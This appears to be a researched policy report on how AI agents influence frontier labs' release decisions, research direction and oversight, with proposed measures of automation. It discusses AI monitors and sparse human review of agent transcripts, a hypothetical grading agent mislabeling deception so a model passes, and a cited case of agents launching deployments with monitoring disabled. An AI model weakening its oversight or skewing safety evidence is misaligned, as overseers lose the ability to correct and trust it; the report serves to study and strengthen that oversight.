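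The public often learns about a model's internal use only after it has begun. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model its employees are already using poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analyzed publicly. The next Risk Report must also discuss how the company decided to start using the model. According to SiliconANGLE, the August report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Decisions about internal use also determine which models the company's research agents run on.

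OpenAI splits the work similarly. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. In a September 2024 statement cited by Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI also gave its board's Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release. Both arrangements date from before agents did much of the company's research.

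### What AI does before the signature

No agent approves anything in either procedure, but agents do much of the work that precedes approval. Pistillo and colleagues, drawing partly on system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), find that agents now generate data and environments for testing models and summarize, filter and analyze the test results. The table follows the invented company's release through these steps, assuming the company uses agents in all these ways and has approval rules like Anthropic's.

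| Step | What people do | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Build the tests | Choose which dangers to look for | Writes many of the test questions and simulated situations |
| Run the tests | Set the result that would block a release | Holds the conversations and grades the answers |
| Summarize the results | Read the summary and a few examples | Groups the results, drops apparent false alarms and picks the examples |
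| Draft the risk assessment | Judge how serious the risks are and write the text | Supplies much of the analysis behind it |
| Check the draft | Look for weak methods and missing evidence | Can suggest problems to look into |
| Decide | Approve the release, refuse it or ask for more tests | Nothing |

Suppose the unclear test concerned honesty. In 400 of the 10,000 conversations, the model claimed to have checked a calculation when it hadn't. The agent that grades the answers labels 380 of these as mathematical mistakes and only 20 as deception. The summary gives a deception rate of 0.2%, well under the company's limit of 1%, and the officer approves the release. Everyone followed the procedure, but if the agent had labeled all 400 as deception, the rate would have been 4% and the rules would have blocked the release.

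Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, that its staff might approve code without fully understanding it, or use a model's help with work that determines whether test results can be trusted. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* takes up a case from the August report in which nobody opened the underlying notebook for three days. People could have opened it at any time, but the scores and summaries looked fine, so they had no obvious reason to.

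Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also anticipates much heavier reliance on AI, which might do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments once it can automate research or dramatically speed it up. The policy recommends that developers then consider carefully whether AI has manipulated key evidence. This is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

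Outside reviewers also check the evidence, though usually late. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on automated research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR also drew on other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. The two officers who approve such a report could therefore reach the right conclusion from a document that doesn't support it, and only someone with separate evidence could tell that the conclusion was right.

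METR saw more than the public did. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, Anthropic showed METR an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research. But outside reviews tend to arrive after the decision. Under the policy, the reviewer in a full external review receives the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and has 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

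### Formal and real authority

The officer in the invented company had the power to decide, but the agents' labels determined the decision. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole describe this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), an economics paper about bosses and their staff. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

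In their model, a superior and a subordinate have to choose one project from several. The projects look alike from the outside and at least one would be a disaster, so picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. Each of the two may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate does, he proposes his own favorite, and she approves it because his informed choice is a better bet than her guess. Call her chance of finding out *E* and his chance *e*. Then:

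**chance that the subordinate decides in effect = (1 − E) × e**

Only the officer would sign approvals, but if she had a 20% chance of understanding the evidence well enough to form her own view, and the agents that prepared it had a 90% chance, the agents would in effect decide 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

This may suit her perfectly well. What matters is how often the subordinate's favorite is also the option she would have chosen with full knowledge. If that chance is *α*:

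**chance that she gets the option she would have chosen = E + (1 − E) × e × α**

When *α* is 0.95, the superior gets the right option about 88% of the time, far more often than if she relied on her own knowledge. When *α* is 0.5, she gets it 56% of the time. A busy superior can therefore safely approve most proposals from a subordinate who wants what she wants. But the officer can't simply assume a high *α* for agents that prepared a safety report on an AI model, because the report is supposed to establish whether such models can be trusted. This is a particular problem if the agents run on an earlier version of the same model.

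Aghion and Tirole also show that a subordinate gains real authority when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both conditions seem common in AI companies, where employees already receive more output from agents than they can read.

The comparison with human staff is limited because a subordinate in the model has his own interests, whereas an agent that labels false claims as arithmetic mistakes may have no preference about the release. But the officer gets the same misleading summary either way. She can raise *E* without reading all 10,000 conversations. If a specialist read twenty of the 380 "mathematical mistakes", the problem would probably be obvious within half an hour. Anthropic's requirement that colleagues look for gaps in a draft should help in the same way, provided that they examine the results as well as the text.

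### An experiment on experts' judgment

Anthropic has tested how readily experts adopt an agent's preferences. *Who's Aligned to Whom? How AI Agents Shape Experts' Research Judgment Calls* (2026), by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, involved 61 analysts experienced in working out cause and effect from data. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

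The analysts advised a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether its advisory program was working and whether to expand it. They had to choose how to measure productivity, how to compare results, which farms to include and how to weight the data, with two reasonable options for each choice. For example, productivity could mean harvest per hectare or harvest per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

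For each choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent argued for, and the researchers did not tell the analysts. The agent could not misrepresent the data, and it had to abandon its position if the evidence contradicted it. If the agent had no influence, the analysts' choices should have matched the assigned options about half the time.

The choices matched 86% of the time. The rate was 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. About 50 in every 100 choices would have matched by chance, which suggests that the agents changed about 36 in every 100, not 86.

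Some analysts stated a preference before the agent argued for an option. They switched 60% of the time when the agent favored the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The difference suggests that the agents also swayed people who already had an opinion.

Most analysts did not seem to notice. Afterward, 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the source. In the final questionnaire, 52% said that the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel reports that the agents had influenced this group about as much as they had influenced the analysts who acknowledged the agent's leading role. The officer in the invented company could likewise be sincere but mistaken in saying that she had made up her own mind.

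The final recommendation is the closest thing in the experiment to a release decision, and the agents seem to have influenced it less than earlier choices. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favored the alternative. If the coin tosses split the 50 analysts about evenly, a gap that size could easily be chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest the influence was weaker because by this stage the analysts had their calculations and a fixed target, a productivity gain of 3–4%. However, the agents had already influenced the choices behind those calculations.

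The honesty test fits that pattern. The company's 1% limit gives the officer a firm standard for the result, so an agent would probably struggle to persuade her to release a model with a 4% deception rate. The agents had their influence earlier, when they decided what counted as deception. A fixed limit is therefore useful only if someone has checked how the agents arrived at the deception rate.

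The experiment shows much less about how companies make release decisions. It covered one task, and the researchers gave the agents a preference to argue for, as UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* points out. An ordinary agent might not argue as hard. Both options were always reasonable, so an analyst lost little by agreeing with the agent, and the result doesn't show that experts would accept a bad recommendation. The whole task took a median of 65 minutes, according to Mediafax, while a release decision can take weeks and involves several people who may disagree. A mistake in a release decision could also harm the public and the decision-makers' careers.

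The agents' influence could be greater in a real company in one respect. The coin tosses made the agents push different analysts in different directions, so their preferences roughly canceled out. Agents that run on the same model may all have the same preference, and if a reviewer asks a second agent to check the first, the second could share the first one's preference.

The analysts who used an agent also made serious errors in method less often (three of 50, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one). Those 11 took a median of 90 minutes. But they had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the difference may have little to do with the agents. The 86% is more reliable, because only chance determined which option each agent favored.

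### How much of the agents' activity people read

A release decision also depends on whether anything has interfered with the tests. An agent that can edit the testing code could make a mistake in it or sabotage it. To catch such problems, companies have AI monitors read transcripts of what each agent did and pass suspicious ones on to people.

Very few reach a person. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. As ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined the August Risk Report, describes the next stage, an automated process removes false alarms and leaves about 50 a week for researchers who specialize in controlling AI systems. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it reports that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand, from which Pistillo and colleagues infer the total:

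| If the monitors flag | Total transcripts a week | Share that people review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in every 1,000 | 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million | 50 ÷ 50 million = 0.0001% |
| 1 in every 1,000 | 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million | 50 ÷ 100 million = 0.00005% |

People therefore review between one in a million and one in two million transcripts. This estimate is rough because both inputs are round numbers and cover only the internal platform that employees use most. The transcripts are also probably short. Anthropic has reported that about 30,000 agents are working at any one time, which would add up to about 5 million hours a week. Across 50 to 100 million transcripts, that is an average of three to six minutes each, so many may record small pieces of routine work.

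OpenAI's figures imply that its monitors passed on between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding sessions for further review. This is a different measure from the share that people at Anthropic read, and it doesn't show that OpenAI is more careful.

People at Anthropic read one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. Suppose that 100 of one week's 100,000 flagged transcripts showed something serious. If people picked 50 at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding even one. In practice an automated process chooses the 50, so the chance of finding one depends almost entirely on how well that process chooses. Anthropic has written that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the steps in which AI summarizes transcripts and people review them. No company has yet published a test of how reliably its human reviewers catch planted problems.

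These figures do not show whether people or AI decide what Anthropic releases. The 50 transcripts concern what agents did, such as whether one ignored an instruction, and the people who read them are not approving a model. The count also leaves out everything that employees read while directing agents and checking their code. A company's officers could test every new model by hand even if nobody there read any transcripts.

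Sparse review affects releases less directly. If the officer's report states that no agent tampered with the tests, that assurance is only as reliable as the monitoring it is based on, and she has no practical way to check it herself.

### Which decisions are reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues find that it remains unclear which consequential decisions developers are committed to reserving for people, however capable their agents become. OpenAI's statement that people decide when to scale up, pause or release a system describes current practice and is not a commitment to continue it. A company could publish a list of decisions that only people may make.

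Anthropic may adopt a firmer rule. Pistillo and colleagues report that it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more AI research. They cite the November 2026 amendment to its Form S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic has not named the decisions or committed to the requirement.

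Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the final decision on risk assessments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It defines the officer as a member of staff, so Anthropic would have to change the policy before an agent could take over that role. The chief executive and the officer can propose a change, but the board has to approve it, and the company must publish it by the day it takes effect.

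Pistillo and colleagues suggest considering a longer list of decisions, including whether to start a costly training run, scale up experiments, use a model inside the company, pause development or weaken the oversight of agents. The last is probably the most important addition, because if agents could relax their own monitoring, people could lose much of their ability to judge the evidence even while making every release decision.

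A very long list of decisions requiring approval could weaken human control, though. If the officer in the invented company had to approve every medium-sized experiment, she would have less time to understand each one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *E* would fall and the agents would gain real authority over the large decisions as well as the small ones. A short list of hard-to-reverse decisions, with enough time to examine each, would probably preserve more human control.

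Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's decisions may soon become stricter. On November 2, the company warned in a filing that it might be approaching its policy's threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that on November 10 the company indicated the threshold should be treated as already reached. Under the policy, once a model crosses that threshold, any Risk Report that covers it must go to at least one outside reviewer if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The reviewer can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewer can criticize the decision but cannot block it.

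A small group will also keep formal authority after the company sells shares. International Business Times Australia reports that the seven founders, who include the chief executive, will together control 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These arrangements determine who prevails in a disagreement, but they don't ensure that those people understand what their agents have prepared.

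Reserving a decision for people works only if agents cannot make it anyway. Pistillo and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that the company's agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled. OpenAI published the case among its reports on misaligned behavior, so presumably nobody had approved what the agents did. The agents had enough access to weaken oversight without formal authority to do so.

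## Ways to measure AI involvement in major decisions

A company's rules list who approves a release, and its records show how much work agents did beforehand, but neither shows how much of the decision the approvers made for themselves.

The figures that companies publish most readily measure how much work agents do rather than who chose it, and they are becoming less informative even about the amount of work. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, so that share can rise by less than ten percentage points. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read the output. They argue that any ratio of agents to people is likely to be inflated at that scale.

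Chan and colleagues warn that setting research direction might be the last important task left to people. Handing it to AI could then speed up research dramatically while barely changing most measures of automation. A useful measure therefore has to track the decisions themselves.

### A form for each major decision

Chan and colleagues propose a short survey about decisions such as launching a training run, deploying a model or dividing computing power between teams. The people involved would fill it in each time they make such a decision, ideally as part of the existing sign-off.

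Suppose the invented company's head of research is dividing 10,000 chips among its four lines of research for the next quarter. An agent reads the teams' requests, drafts three possible divisions and recommends the one that raises mathematics from 2,000 chips to 3,000, partly at the expense of safety testing. She accepts it after moving 100 chips back to safety testing. Her completed form, adapted from Chan and colleagues' questions, might look like this:

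| Question | Her answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI generate the options? | Yes | The agent drafted all three divisions |
| Did AI supply analysis that informed the decision? | Yes | It estimated what each line would gain from more chips |
| Did AI draft the memo? | Yes | She rewrote two paragraphs |
| Did people adopt an AI recommendation without significant change? | Yes | She moved 1% of the chips |
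| Did AI flag a risk that changed the decision? | No | A colleague objected to the cut in safety testing |
| How crucial was AI, from 1 to 5? | 2 | She felt that it had mostly saved her time |
| What oversight did people exercise over the AI? | A colleague read the memo | Nobody checked the estimates |

The rating of 2 is hard to reconcile with the four "yes" answers above it. The "yes" answers deserve more weight, because an outsider could check them against the drafts, while the rating depends on her impression of her own thinking. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. She could also be sincerely wrong, like many of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment on experts' judgment. A simple check would be to have her record her preferred division on the form before opening the agent's memo. If she had planned to give mathematics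 2,200 chips and ended up giving it 3,000, the difference would be some evidence of influence that she might not have noticed.

The form takes a few minutes to fill in, but agreeing on which decisions count is harder, so Chan and colleagues rate the survey's feasibility as low to moderate. For example, if the company surveyed only decisions about more than 1,000 chips, it would miss a series of smaller decisions that together affected just as many.

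The form also doesn't show whether the decision was good. To find out, Chan and colleagues propose that companies re-examine samples of AI-produced work and record the defects, their severity, when they were found, and what kind of review the work had received. This might reveal that the agent had counted the same gain in mathematics twice, but it couldn't easily establish that 3,000 chips was the wrong number, because the company never tried another.

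### Where researchers' time goes

Surveys rely on what people remember and admit, so Chan and colleagues also suggest software that tracks what is on researchers' screens. An AI system would sort the activity into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output. The company would then regularly report the mean and median share of time spent on each category. This method requires building the software, and many employees would dislike being tracked.

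These records are good evidence that agents have taken over work, but weak evidence about who sets research direction. If a researcher used to spend four hours a week designing experiments and now spends two, she may have handed half of the design to agents, or she may be testing simpler ideas. The software also misses any thinking she does away from her computer. Chan and colleagues' measure of how a company divides its computing power could help distinguish these explanations, because the share used to run agents would probably have risen if they had taken over the design work.

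Time tracking is more useful for judging review. Suppose a researcher spends eight hours a week checking 40 reports from agents, or 12 minutes on each. Half a year later she still spends eight hours, but on 120 reports, so each one gets four minutes. Her time records are the same in both periods, so the company can see the decline in scrutiny only if it also counts the reports.

### What agents may do without asking

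A permission list shows what human approval, if any, an AI agent needs for each significant action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or deploying a model. Surveys and time records don't capture these rules. Companies already set them when they give agents access to their systems, so compiling the list mostly means collecting the settings from each team and keeping them up to date.

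Actual practice can differ from the list, because teams grant exceptions or approve requests without reading them. Pistillo and colleagues add that when a tool blocks risky actions, its users can change which ones it blocks. Another of Chan and colleagues' measures is a record of incidents in which agents evaded controls. This would partly correct for the problem, but it would miss evasions that nobody noticed.

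A list of permissions can also understate how much agents can do together. Suppose the invented company lets an agent start any experiment that uses less than 100 chip-hours (one chip running for 100 hours, or 100 chips for one hour). If 50 agents each start ten experiments of 90 chip-hours in one week, every experiment is within the rules, but together they use 45,000 chip-hours, about 13% of what the mathematics line's 2,000 chips can provide in that time.

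Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the total computing power that agents, including groups that can coordinate, may spend on experiments at their own discretion. They would also record agents' access to training runs and to the tests used on new models. They single out computing power because it limits how much research anyone can do, however good their ideas are. A company could manipulate this figure fairly easily, though. If a researcher approved all 500 experiments with one click, the company could report that its agents had no discretionary computing power, even though the research had not changed.

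Pistillo and colleagues would combine this with automation levels for each line of research. The levels indicate how much of the work agents lead, and the computing power indicates how much they could do when leading it. The risk is greatest where both are high. But Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks, so a company that rated 200 lines separately would need over 12,000 ratings each time. AI would almost certainly have to produce them, which brings back the problem of Claude judging its own share of the work.

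Pistillo and colleagues' list of decisions reserved for people could also include which saved version of a model to keep developing and when to retire a model. Companies would also describe every case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Deciding what to put on the list would take work, but publishing it would take a developer very little more.

### Planting flawed proposals

Reserving a decision for a person is of little value if that person approves whatever an agent proposes. To test this, Pistillo and colleagues suggest deliberately giving decision-makers flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. US airport security similarly tests screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto their X-ray displays. In the invented company, a planted proposal might recommend a full-size training run based on a four-point gain in mathematics, even though the training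 data included test problems. Someone would have to stop the run if the officer approved it.

Suppose the company plants 20 flawed proposals in a year and its officers reject 13, a rejection rate of 65%. With so few cases, the result could differ a good deal from the rate they would achieve over many more. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.21**

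That gives a range of 44% to 86%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives 43% to 82%, so the officers might miss more than half of such flaws or fewer than one in five. If they rejected 16 the following year, the rate would rise to 80%, but chance could easily explain the improvement.

Narrowing the margin to five points would take about 350 planted proposals, far more than a company could hide among its major decisions. If it makes 40 such decisions a year, adding even 20 planted proposals would make one in three fake, and the officers would soon learn to expect them. People tend to be more careful when they suspect a test, so the measured rate would probably be too high. A company could plant flaws in smaller decisions instead, but people may examine a routine experiment less closely than a release.

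The result also depends on which flaws are planted. Suppose ten of the 20 flaws were obvious and ten subtle, and the officers rejected nine of the proposals with obvious flaws and four of those with subtle ones. The company could have reported 90% by planting only obvious flaws. It should also report the share of sound proposals that officers reject, because an officer who rejected every proposal would score 100%. Even with these problems, a planted-flaw test is probably the best of the proposed measures of whether human approval is a real check, because it observes what people do with a bad recommendation. If officers rejected only three of 20 flawed proposals, that would be alarming despite the small sample.

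### What developers have tried

No developer appears to have published the full version of any of these measures. Some have published something close.

| Measure | Closest published example |
|---|---|
| Form for each major decision | OpenAI's questions to staff about where the key ideas behind Astra came from |
| Researchers' time | Anthropic's figures on the share of interactive sessions spent directing agents |
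| Permission list | None |
| Automation levels by line of research | Anthropic's shares for the whole company |
| Computing power at agents' discretion | Google's statement that agents control part of the computing power set aside for Gemini |
| Decisions reserved for people | Anthropic's policy on who decides about risk assessments |
| Reserved decisions that agents made anyway | OpenAI's reports on misaligned behavior, which cover some related cases |
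| Rejection of planted proposals | None |

Companies may well use some of these measures privately. They must have permission settings of some kind, and they track computing power closely because it is expensive. Planting flaws also has a partial precedent. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has put failures into records of agents' work to test whether AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI would catch them. The proposed test would instead cover the people who approve decisions.

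### What RAND and California propose

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation paper, identifies three things that are not systematically reported: the share of research that AI automates, the computing power that goes to experiments directed by AI, and how far improvements in models come from AI's ideas. Anthropic's index addresses the first for a single company. The paper also finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda, but this is only mildly reassuring because companies don't have to disclose such a system.

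California's Government Operations Agency went further in a November 2026 report to the governor. It proposed requiring developers to report automation levels and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Licensed outside organizations would assess developers and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The proposals are not binding unless the state legislature passes them.

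RAND, California, and Pistillo and colleagues all want figures on computing power, but they would count different things. Suppose the invented company uses 60,000 chip-hours in one week to run its agents, 30,000 on experiments that agents designed and people approved, and 5,000 on experiments that agents started on their own.

| Proposal | What it would count | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| California | Computing power for automating AI development | 60,000 or 95,000, depending on whether it includes the experiments |
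| RAND | Experiments directed by AI | 35,000 |
| Pistillo and colleagues | Experiments at agents' discretion | 5,000 |

California's total could double because a company bought more coding help, with no change in who chooses the experiments. RAND's figure is a closer measure of who sets research direction, and Pistillo and colleagues' is closer still. Of the three, only RAND asks where the ideas behind improvements came from. That question is the most informative about who sets direction, but it is also the hardest to answer from records, since an agent's suggestion and a researcher's hunch often end up in the same plan.

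The difference matters in practice for California, because the agency also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor "without human input". To enforce such a cap, officials would have to know whether people had made a real contribution to the design. They couldn't learn that from a total for computing power, but they might from decision forms and tests with planted proposals.

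### Whether companies should have to report

Governments need time to respond if agents take over major decisions. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI systems, explains that faster development could outpace the work of assessing risks and testing safeguards. Pistillo and colleagues add that a plan for containing a dangerous AI system may fail if it relies on someone at the company noticing the problem, but agents run the whole line of research. Chan and colleagues concede that most of their measures would detect automation only after it had happened, which is a reason to start collecting them early.

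Commercial secrecy is the most serious objection. A form on how a company divides its chips would show competitors what it is prioritizing, and Chan and colleagues rate the survey's sensitivity as high. But secrecy can also hurt the company that insists on it, by making outsiders doubt the findings. Anthropic withheld much of the evidence behind METR's assessment, saying it could help competitors. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats that explanation with suspicion. METR also dropped a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, according to Pistillo and colleagues. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post on the blog Hyperdimensional by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that some researchers at rival companies doubted METR's results, and attributes the study's perceived lack of rigor largely to the redactions.

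Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into industry-wide totals. Confidential reporting would meet most of the objection that disclosure helps competitors, but totals would hide the cases that matter. If agents control 2% of the computing power at each of four companies and 42% at a fifth, the average is an unremarkable 10%. The objection is also much weaker for some measures. For example, a list of decisions reserved for people would reveal almost nothing a competitor could use.

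Companies could also distort their answers. Chan and colleagues think some might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company seeking investors might instead overstate it. Outside checks would help, but companies usually choose and pay their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, CalMatters reports. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign auditors instead.

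Some measures take much more work to report than others. Among those that show how automation affects oversight, Chan and colleagues recommend starting with the decision survey, time tracking and permission lists because they are the most feasible, while retrospectives on defects take the most effort. *Iron Makes Iron* raises the concern that fear of recursive self-improvement will lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, though it supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. A requirement to report the total computing power used for automation is more open to this criticism than a requirement to report who makes decisions, because it covers an engineer's harmless coding assistant as well as an agent that chooses its own experiments.

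Companies may define the same terms differently. One might count a glance at a summary as human review while another counts only a full check of the data, so the first would look more careful than it was. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a US government body, to write a common standard, and Chan and colleagues suggest having outside organizations run the same survey at every company. Until companies share definitions, each company's figures are mainly useful for comparison with its own earlier ones, provided it keeps its definitions the same.

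## What measured productivity gains show

Published figures for how much AI helps people who write software or build AI models range from a 19% slowdown to a twelvefold gain. Much of the spread comes from differences in what was measured: minutes per task, lines of code, finished products, people's impressions of their own output, or improvement in the models themselves.

An uplift is a ratio, and it means little until somebody names the output:

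**uplift = output with AI ÷ output without AI**

Suppose that with agents the mathematics team writes eight times as much code in a quarter, runs three times as many experiments, and raises its test score by four points where it would have managed three. Its uplift is 8 in code, 3 in experiments and about 1.3 in progress on the test. Nobody can infer one of these from another, and none of them reveals who chose the experiments. (OpenAI's agent success rates are something else again, since they measure how reliable agents are.)

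The productivity ratio is hard to measure mainly because nobody can observe what the team would have done in the same quarter without AI. Every study therefore needs a substitute for the denominator, such as similar tasks done by hand, an earlier year, or the team's own guess.

### Time per task

Random assignment is the most trustworthy substitute, and METR used it in a 2025 trial that IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes. The 16 developers in the trial had contributed to large open-source projects for years. Each listed real tasks that needed doing, from bug fixes to new features. METR then randomly chose which of those tasks the developer could use AI for, so the same people worked both with and without it. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

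Developers in the trial took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and even afterward they believed it had made them 20% faster. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the study, told IBM that the reason for this gap was not yet clear from the trial. Quentin Anthony, a participant, compared the model to a button that people keep pressing even if it has only a 1% chance of solving the whole problem at once.

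The slowdown finding is now out of date. It came from 16 people who knew their projects extremely well and used tools from early 2025. The misperception is likely to last longer, because it depends on people's ability to judge their own speed as much as on the tools. It is a reason to distrust any figure based on asking staff how much faster they work.

METR repeated the exercise with newer models. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to February 2026, says the new data suggest that recent models do speed developers up materially. However, the method had stopped working properly. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work and presumably didn't want to risk having to do it by hand.

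This kind of selection can hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI, and AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and the other five to 54 minutes. Across all ten, AI saves 38% of the time. If she keeps three of the 20-minute tasks out of the study, the measured saving on the remaining seven is 26%. For this reason, METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

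Many developers had also begun to run agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task hard to interpret. If a developer gives four agents one task each, every task would have taken her two hours by hand, and all four agents finish after three hours, then each task took 50% longer but she got eight hours of work done in three.

METR has been exploring alternatives, including automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents. This analysis needs an estimate of how long a person would have taken, so the comparison again depends on a guess. Anthropic's own examples have the same weakness. In one, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Anthropic says Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours, when the work would normally take two to three days. That estimate may well be right, but Anthropic chose the example, and companies are unlikely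 to publish cases where an agent wasted time.

### Code and finished products

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere, the same account uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline. The difference is probably small, because lines per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and only began to climb in 2025. But including 2025 raises the baseline, so an eightfold increase over 2021 to 2025 is slightly larger than one over 2024.

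Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their quality. An agent might write 300 lines where a person would have written 100. Many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

Some of the code would also never have been written without AI. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But nobody would have spent four years on those errors, so Anthropic gained the benefit of having fewer of them, which may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

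Kwa (2026) estimates what an eightfold increase in code implies about research. Assuming that each line is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, he finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total effective output under several standard economic models. Kwa works at METR but wrote the July note as his own opinion, and he says that others there disagree and that only Claude checked the mathematics.

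A simple version of such a model shows how much depends on the assumptions. Economists often multiply two kinds of work together, with an exponent for the importance of each:

**research output = codeˢ × other work¹⁻ˢ**

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by a factor of 8ˢ, where *s* is coding's share of the work's importance. That factor is about 2.8 if the share is one half and 2 if it is one third. If half of the lines are padding, useful code has only quadrupled, and the factors fall to 2 and about 1.6. Kwa's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, which Anthropic's own caveat puts in doubt.

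In data from outside Anthropic, He and colleagues (July 2026) report that the number of pull requests among 802 developers was 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to accept. Pull requests are a somewhat better measure than lines of code because someone has to judge each batch worth submitting, but a developer can raise the count by splitting one large change into three.

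Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by 30%. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be narrower. Still, judging by coding activity alone would badly overestimate how much more software reached the public. Releases are also an imperfect measure of research progress, because a team can ship more versions of a program without learning anything new.

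"Speedup" can also mean how much faster a program runs. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These results are impressive as a test of ability, but if a program takes up 1% of a team's computing time, making it 52 times faster saves slightly less than 1% of that computing time.

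### What staff say about their own output

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This condition is sensible because it excludes work like the 800 fixes, which people took on only because AI had reduced the effort involved. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible.

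In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR objected to an earlier staff survey's small sample, its framing, and its overly coarse answer options. If a survey asks only whether a model could replace a researcher, for example, a model that nearly could gets the same "no" as one that is nowhere close. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, which matters more in a small sample.

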